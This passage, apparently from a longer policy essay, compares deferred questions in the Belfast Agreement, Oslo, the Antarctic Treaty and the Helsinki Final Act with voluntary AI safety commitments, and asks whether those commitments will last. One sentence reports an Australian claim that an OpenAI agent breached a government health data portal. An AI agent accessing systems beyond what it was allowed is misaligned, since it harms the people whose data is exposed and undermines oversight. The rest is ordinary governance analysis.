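On 22 May 1998, voters approved the agreement by 71% in Northern Ireland and over 94% in the Republic, according to *The Belfast/Good Friday Agreement*. The two years for disarmament would therefore end in May 2000. By April 1999 the IRA had given up no weapons and Trimble was refusing to form a government with Sinn Féin. In *IRA arms impasse*, a letter to a newspaper, Tansey (1999) wrote that Trimble claimed the agreement obliged the IRA to start disarming first, and that Gerry Adams, the leader of Sinn Féin, called this false. Adams was right that the text set no such condition, but with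 almost half of the two years gone, it was fair to ask whether Sinn Féin was really using its influence. According to The Independent, the British and Irish governments told republicans that spring that they would have to carry out some disarmament before Sinn Féin could enter government.

Trimble gave way first, and a government including Sinn Féin took office in December 1999. The IRA still had not begun to disarm by February 2000, so Britain suspended the government, using a power the agreement had not given it. Britain restored the government that May, after the IRA promised to put its weapons "completely and verifiably beyond use". The two-year deadline passed the same month, and the British and Irish governments moved it to June 2001.

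Trimble resigned as first minister in July 2001 because the IRA had not begun to disarm. Britain twice suspended the government for a single day, each time giving the parties six more weeks to fill his post. In October 2001 the IRA put some weapons beyond use for the first time. A year later Britain suspended the government again over allegations of IRA spying, this time until May 2007. McCambridge's *Trimble warned that review of Assembly must include decommissioning* describes files that show Trimble's "incredulity" in 2003 that the two governments had proposed a conference on the assembly's work without mentioning weapons.

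On 26 September 2005 the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain, reported that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use. The commissioners had watched, along with a Catholic priest and a Methodist minister. The commission did not publish an inventory, and the IRA allowed no photographs. This secrecy let the IRA disarm without appearing to surrender, but it left many unionists unconvinced. By then, the ambiguity that had helped Trimble sign the agreement had contributed to the end of his career. He had lost his seat in Parliament, and most unionists had turned to the Democratic Unionist Party, which had opposed the agreement.

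### Does having a way to decide explain the difference?

Belfast postponed two questions, and it handled the weapons much as Oslo had handled permanent status.

| | Oslo: permanent status | Belfast: sovereignty | Belfast: disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 1999 | None | May 2000 |
| Who decides | Both sides, by agreement | Voters | Nobody, though a commission verifies |
| If nothing happens | Israel keeps the powers it has not transferred | Northern Ireland stays British | Paramilitaries keep their weapons, and power-sharing may stop |
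| Result | No settlement | No poll so far | The IRA finished in 2005 |

The disarmament clause had a deadline but no agreed judge, and the IRA missed the deadline by more than five years but eventually disarmed. So the lack of a decision procedure can't by itself explain why Oslo failed. Delay in Northern Ireland hurt both sides, because Sinn Féin and the unionists both lost their ministers whenever unionists stopped sharing power, whereas delay under Oslo hurt the Palestinians much more than Israel. In Northern Ireland, the commission also gave the IRA a way to prove that it had acted. Outside pressure on the IRA grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after a huge bank robbery in 2004 that the police blamed on it.

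The earlier history is another reason not to give the voting rule too much credit. Britain provided for polls on Northern Ireland's status in a 1973 law and held one that March. Nationalists boycotted it, almost everyone who voted chose the United Kingdom, and the conflict went on for another 25 years. In 1998, however, republicans accepted such a vote, and Ireland gave up its constitutional claim to the north. The procedure worked better once both sides had agreed to it, and they agreed partly because they were already tired of fighting. The IRA had declared ceasefires in 1994 and 1997, before the agreement.

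Choosing who votes can also decide the result. Nationalists gave up their old demand that the whole island decide together when they accepted a vote in Northern Ireland alone. Israel and the PLO would have had to agree on whether settlers, or Palestinian refugees living abroad, could take part in a vote on the West Bank. They disagreed about whose land it was, so they would probably have disagreed about who could vote on it. Oslo's lack of a voting rule was therefore at least partly a result of the dispute over the land.

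The rule still seems to have made a difference in Northern Ireland. It lets unionists feel secure while they have a majority, and gives republicans a way to win without weapons. Neither side gains legally by seizing territory, since only votes count. The hardest test would come if 51% voted for a united Ireland. Unionists would then have to accept the loss of the state they had signed the agreement to keep, and nobody knows how many would.

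## What makes a deferral last, and whether AI commitments have it

The Antarctic claimants have left the question of ownership open for more than sixty years, while the Oslo accords gave way to an uprising after seven. Together with Taiwan and Northern Ireland, these cases suggest an argument about AI:

1. An agreement that leaves a disputed question open tends to last if the question seldom needs an answer, no party gains by acting in the meantime, the parties can observe each other's conduct, and all of them gain from the arrangement.
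2. AI commitments lack most of these conditions.
3. AI commitments will therefore not last long unless their parties change them.

The third step is the prediction that developers and governments will stop following the texts, or will no longer agree even roughly on what following them involves. The texts themselves may well survive, since keeping a non-binding text in place takes no effort, and nobody has revoked even the White House commitments of 2023.

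### The four conditions

If a question seldom needs an answer, the parties have few occasions to quarrel about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ownership of Antarctica has a 2% chance each year of becoming a practical problem. The chance of going 20 years without one is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Suppose also that developers release four frontier models a year, each with a 10% chance of starting a dispute over whether its risks are "severe". The chance of going one year without a dispute is 0.9^4, or about 66%. On these numbers, the AI promise is roughly as likely to be tested in one year as the Antarctic one is in twenty.

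The second condition matters because parties are more willing to wait if they lose nothing by it. Israel could build settlements while it negotiated, whereas under article IV of the Antarctic Treaty a new station adds nothing to a country's legal claim. Parties also need to observe each other, because a government that can't tell whether its rivals are waiting has a reason to stop waiting. And a party that gets nothing from the arrangement has little reason to put up with the other side's lapses.

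The table includes the Helsinki Final Act, a declaration on European security that 35 states signed in 1975. It leaves out the AI summit declarations, which commit their signatories to too little for anyone to tell whether they are complying.

| Text | Question left open | Seldom arises | No gain from acting first | Conduct visible | All parties gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Who owns the land | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
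| Taiwan communiqués, 1972–82 | Whether Taiwan belongs to China | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Whether Europe's borders were final, and whether human rights were each state's own affair | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Oslo Accords, 1993–95 | The future of the West Bank and Gaza | No | No | Yes | No |
| Belfast Agreement, 1998: sovereignty | Whether Northern Ireland stays British | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
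| Belfast Agreement, 1998: weapons | Whether the IRA had to start disarming before Sinn Féin took office | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Which models the promises cover, and how much testing is enough | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | What level of risk is intolerable | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| US-China arrangement, 2026 | Who may limit a country's frontier development | Partly | No | No | Partly |
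| White House Accord, 2026 | Whether a law should follow, and what makes controls "robust" | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Several of these entries are open to dispute. Argentina and Chile act as though having families at their Antarctic bases helps their claims, but no state has gained territory that way. Nobody has had to decide Taiwan's status since 1972, though every arms sale and official visit raises the question. The IRA kept some leverage by holding on to its weapons, but Sinn Féin lost its ministers as a result, so "partly" seems a fair entry.

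For the AI texts, the most important entry is the "no" under acting first. A developer that releases a model early can win customers. Under one reading of the July 2023 White House text, it also raises the frontier that determines which later models the promises cover. A developer would also lose customers over an unsafe release if the harm came quickly and people could trace it to the company, but a model that makes a pandemic slightly more likely may earn money for years before anything happens. Each developer gains from restraint if its rivals do the same and loses if they don't, so the last column has "partly" for the company texts.

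The first "partly" for the United States and China may soon become a "no". VOA reported that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have asked Washington to restrain OpenAI, and Washington would have had to decide whether another state could make such a request.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The four conditions come largely from the cases they are meant to explain, so another case gives them a fairer test. On 1 August 1975, the leaders of the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European country signed *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), which they stated was "not eligible for registration" with the United Nations as a treaty. *The Helsinki Process* (2019) calls it "politically binding" instead. That history was written by the staff of the Helsinki Commission, an American government body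 that monitors compliance with the act.

The Soviet Union had proposed such an agreement as early as 1954. It mainly wanted a substitute for a peace treaty that would confirm Europe's post-war borders and communist rule in the east. Western governments wanted to avoid formally recognising either, and to get commitments on human rights in return. The Final Act has wording that suited both sides. Its third principle makes frontiers "inviolable", which a Soviet official could read as final. But its first principle lets states change their frontiers "by peaceful means and by agreement", so a West German official could still hope to reunite Germany.

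The principles on domestic affairs leave a similar gap. The sixth bans intervention in a state's "internal affairs", and the seventh promises respect for human rights. The Soviet government could call any criticism of its prisons an intervention. Its critics could answer that human rights were no longer purely internal, because 35 governments had listed them among the principles "guiding their mutual relations". The signatories added that each principle should be interpreted in the light of the others, but this didn't settle which reading was right.

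The Soviet leadership seems not to have thought the seventh principle required it to change. The National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) describes a report in which Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, counted 860 political prisoners and concluded that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents despite foreign attention. Yet in August 1975 Soviet newspapers had printed the whole Final Act, including the humanitarian articles, and the Act required each state to publish the text. A history of the dissident movement excerpted by the Archive offers only one explanation for the publication, that the KGB believed the movement was finished, but Moscow may also have been keeping a promise it thought harmless.

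In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to tell the other signatories of the Helsinki Final Act about Soviet violations. A KGB report from that November, reproduced in the Bukovsky Archive's *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (2018), accused them of the "subversive goal" of casting doubt on the sincerity of Soviet efforts to carry out the Act. KGB chairman Yuri Andropov said that Orlov had urged an American diplomat to have Western governments use the group's information at the signatories' next meeting, in Belgrade, and that the KGB was taking steps to end the group's activities. The KGB arrested Orlov in February 1977, and he was still awaiting trial when the Belgrade meeting opened that autumn.

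The Belgrade meeting took place because the Final Act had scheduled it. During the negotiations, the signatories had argued over how permanent the follow-up should be, according to an American briefing paper in the Ford Library. They settled on one meeting, where they would decide whether to hold more. At each meeting, they then agreed to hold another. Western diplomats used the meetings to raise the cases of imprisoned dissidents, while the Soviet side could go on citing the principles on borders and non-intervention. Each side could keep its own reading of the Final Act but was regularly reminded of the other's.

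For about ten years this changed little. The Belgrade meeting produced no new commitments, and the Madrid meeting, from 1980 to 1983, produced only slight advances. Meanwhile the Soviet Union persecuted the monitors, let fewer people emigrate and invaded Afghanistan. Soviet conduct improved during the Vienna meeting of 1986 to 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

The Helsinki Commission credits the process with a "pivotal role" in ending the Cold War. That judgement needs some discounting, because Congress created the Commission to promote the human rights reading, and Gorbachev had economic reasons to reform. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the Final Act gave dissidents and Western diplomats words that Moscow had already accepted. Henry Kissinger, whose State Department had opposed the Commission's creation, admitted in 2005 that he had not expected the provisions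 to have such an impact. The Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* concludes that the recognition of borders proved a formality, while the human rights commitments lasted. In 1990 Germany reunited by agreement, as the Western reading allowed.

This counts against the first premise. The human rights question came up with every arrest, and Moscow thought it gained by jailing its critics. The text and the meetings lasted anyway, and in the 1990s the meetings became a permanent organisation, the OSCE. The parties had a fixed occasion to return to the dispute, and the four conditions don't include one. They also had people inside the Soviet Union who were willing to go to prison to report on it.

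Some parts of the arrangement have held up better than others. Russia now regularly blocks consensus in the OSCE. It also seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, breaking the promise about frontiers that Moscow had wanted most in 1975.

The AI summits form a series, as the Helsinki meetings did, but each host has chosen a new theme. No summit is known to have reviewed the signatories' record the way diplomats did in Belgrade.

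### How much the cases can prove

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only six historical cases. With so few, it is easy to keep the theory by adding a condition whenever a case doesn't fit. Taiwan and Helsinki have both done better than their rows would suggest. Deterrence is a good explanation for Taiwan, and follow-up meetings are a good explanation for Helsinki, but a theory that adds a condition for every exception can't predict much about AI.

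These cases are also famous, because they either lasted surprisingly long or collapsed violently. Few people write books about agreements that quietly lapse, such as the joint statement on Antarctica that Russia now says has lost its relevance. If many forgotten agreements met all four conditions and failed anyway, the first premise would be false, but we couldn't tell from the famous cases alone.

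Another problem is that the Antarctic Treaty and the Belfast Agreement's rule on sovereignty, the only two rows with "yes" for all four conditions, both rest on binding treaties. The communiqués and the Final Act are not binding. Perhaps the first two deferrals have held because of their legal force, and the four conditions merely accompany it. However, Oslo used the language of binding obligation throughout and still collapsed.

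The conditions are also hard to separate. Antarctica's ice makes the land nearly worthless, so its ownership seldom matters, nobody gains much by grabbing it, and nobody minds inspectors. The first three conditions may therefore be mostly effects of a single cause, low stakes. This would weaken the theory but not the prediction about AI, where the stakes are higher than in any of the historical cases except perhaps Taiwan.

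Finally, anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case turned out. In 1994 an observer could reasonably have entered "yes" for Oslo in the last column, since Israel had won recognition from the PLO and the Palestinians had begun to govern themselves. The entry is "no" because delay harmed the Palestinians, but that harm became obvious only later.

The first premise is therefore better as a guide to where trouble will start than as a universal rule. The second condition has the best support, because the Oslo case shows how acting first can prevent a bargain that had been possible.

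### What research on treaties adds

A much larger body of evidence concerns binding treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, set out to combine every quantitative study of whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Only 82 reported their results well enough to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with one of the researchers, Mathieu Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

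Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. They compared four features of these treaties: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific sanction, was associated with better results.

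On its face, this counts against the AI texts, because none of them provides for sanctions. The Seoul commitments rely mainly on transparency and the White House Accord on oversight, and the review found no measurable effect from either.

However, the review does not cover agreements like these, because it included only treaties between more than two countries. That excludes company pledges, non-binding declarations and any agreement between only the United States and China. The review also measured whether a treaty achieved its aims, not how long it lasted. The Antarctic Treaty's main achievement is that nobody has fought over the continent, which is hard to measure because there is no Antarctica without a treaty to compare it with.

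The finding on enforcement is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way. Governments may agree to sanctions mostly for rules they already mean to follow, in which case the sanctions would reflect their willingness to comply rather than cause them to comply. The lack of a measurable effect also does not prove that a treaty did nothing. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, acknowledges that some treaties may not have been studied rigorously enough.

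One result is more encouraging for non-binding texts. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found the largest ones, while those that started from ratification found much smaller effects and those that started from entry into force found none, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He takes this to mean that treaties work mainly through negotiation and social pressure, and a non-binding text can have both. But governments may also sign treaties when they have already decided to change, in which case the signature changes nothing. The result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the one on enforcement, because nobody can impose a treaty's sanctions before it is in force, although governments might prepare for them in advance.

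There is less research on voluntary agreements, and its findings are no more encouraging. The World Health Organization has a voluntary code that asks countries not to recruit doctors and nurses from places that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that most of the informed people interviewed in four high-income countries said the code had led to no significant change in policy. The answers were much the same after eleven months and after four years. The study draws on earlier work that says such an agreement needs three things: incentives that match the participants' own interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise non-compliance, and well-funded groups that press for it. AI developers face pressure from campaigners, but the texts of their commitments so far provide few such incentives or institutions.

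Other work is more hopeful about "soft" law. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* cites evidence that various mechanisms have secured compliance with it, and recommends that independent reviewers check what states report about themselves. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that the right mechanism depends on the problem. Trade rules work through reciprocity, because a country hurt by a new tariff can withdraw a benefit in return. Disarmament relies on inspection, because every state has an interest in whether the others comply. Frontier AI is closer to disarmament in this respect. If one company releases a dangerous model, a rival does nothing for public safety by releasing another. So the review's finding on oversight is a weak reason to give up on auditors, especially since the review combines treaties on very different problems.

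### Companies, speed and outside observers

The second premise treats companies like states, but a company is subject to a government. California can already penalise a developer that ignores its own safety framework, whereas nobody can penalise Chile in the same way. Employees may also leave or speak out, and customers can go elsewhere. These pressures might hold a company to a promise that the table suggests it will break.

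Companies are worse partners than states in other ways. The same seven states have claimed parts of Antarctica since the 1940s, but an AI company can appear within a year and overtake companies that have signed commitments without signing any itself. It can also change owners or run out of money. Where the pressure to keep a promise comes from a law, the promise lasts because of that law.

The speed of progress supports the premise. One estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is that the length of tasks leading models can complete at least 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Length here means how long a skilled person would take. At that rate, models can handle tasks about seven times as long after a year. This doesn't mean they become seven times as dangerous, and such tests cover only some kinds of work. But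 a company that wrote its thresholds last winter has probably had to apply them several times since, to models it had not seen when it wrote them.

The premise is weakest on observation, which the parties could improve without settling anything else. If the external auditors due under the White House Accord published their findings, instead of reporting only to each company's board, rivals and governments could see much more of what each company does. The table's entry for observation might then change from "partly" to "yes".

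The United States and China would need longer to arrange a way to observe each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He expected the channel's durability to depend on how well it protected sensitive information. In mid-November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the channel without saying whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wondered who would represent each side. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option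 to contain chip row* reported that the Shenzhen summit a few days later brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

Even with a working channel, governments would share only what they chose to, whereas Antarctic inspectors can look inside any station, even if its owner would prefer they didn't.

Better observation may not help much if the second condition still fails. Everyone could see the Israeli settlements, and the Oslo talks still failed. An auditor who reports that a rival is cutting corners gives a careful company evidence against that rival, but also a reason to cut corners itself. Auditors would help most if combined with something that made rushing less profitable, such as a common limit on pace or a fine larger than the gain from releasing early. A common limit faces obstacles in US antitrust law and distrust of China, and a fine would require legislation.

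### Whether a short life would be a failure

Some commitments are useful because something better replaces them, whereas the third premise assumes that a commitment ought to last. The informal understanding behind the Antarctic research of 1957 and 1958 covered only 18 months, but the twelve governments turned it into a treaty in 1959.

The pledge to clean up the North Sea is another example. In 1987 the governments around it promised, in a non-binding declaration, to halve the nutrients and dangerous substances entering the sea by 1995. In 1991 the European Community passed binding directives on sewage and farm nitrates that served much the same purpose. The governments largely met their target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen.

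A treaty can take years to negotiate, and its benefits come even later. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which examines the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, lists this delay among the main disadvantages of treaties, along with the risk that negotiations fail or produce something unworkable. A voluntary promise can at least apply in the meantime.

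Some AI commitments have already led to laws and institutions that do not depend on them. Safety frameworks began as company policies, became a promise in Seoul in 2024 and have been a legal duty for large developers in California since January 2026. That duty would remain even if every company abandoned the Seoul text. Some Chinese regulations also developed from earlier pledges. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) counts Britain's AI Safety Institute among the practical results of the Bletchley summit. The institute, since renamed, still tests models, whatever happens to the Bletchley Declaration.

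The order of events does not prove that the Seoul commitments led to California's law. The state's legislators had their own reasons to act and might have passed the same law without the Seoul meeting. The commitments more plausibly shaped what the law requires, since it calls for the kind of document that companies had already agreed to write.

The American federal government provides the best evidence on the other side. In 2023 the White House described its voluntary commitments as a bridge to government action. Three years later, the administration responded to growing concern about AI with more voluntary commitments. The White House had ordered a voluntary review system for frontier models in June, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), judged that it "apparently went in the other direction" with the September Accord, towards lighter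 regulation. When a voluntary commitment persuades legislators to hold off, it delays the legislation that would replace it.

The international texts have a similar problem. DFRLab points out that the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 mentions neither the new United Nations scientific panel on AI nor the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva that July. A declaration meant to lead to stronger institutions would presumably have mentioned the ones already being set up.

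So the third premise is too strong. A commitment that lasts two years can be a success if a law or an institution takes over its role before companies stop honoring it. The signatories can make this more likely by writing down what should replace the commitment, by when, and what happens if nothing does. The Helsinki signatories wrote down the place and year of their next meeting, whereas the Accord's signatories wrote that a law may make sense "over time".

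The administration will have a chance to be more definite when its Super Intelligence Force reports on AI's risks and opportunities. Trump announced this group of officials on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report, according to Crowell & Moring, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027, just after the companies' last deadline under the Accord. The officials could propose turning the four layers of controls into law, or they could cite the companies' progress as a reason not to.
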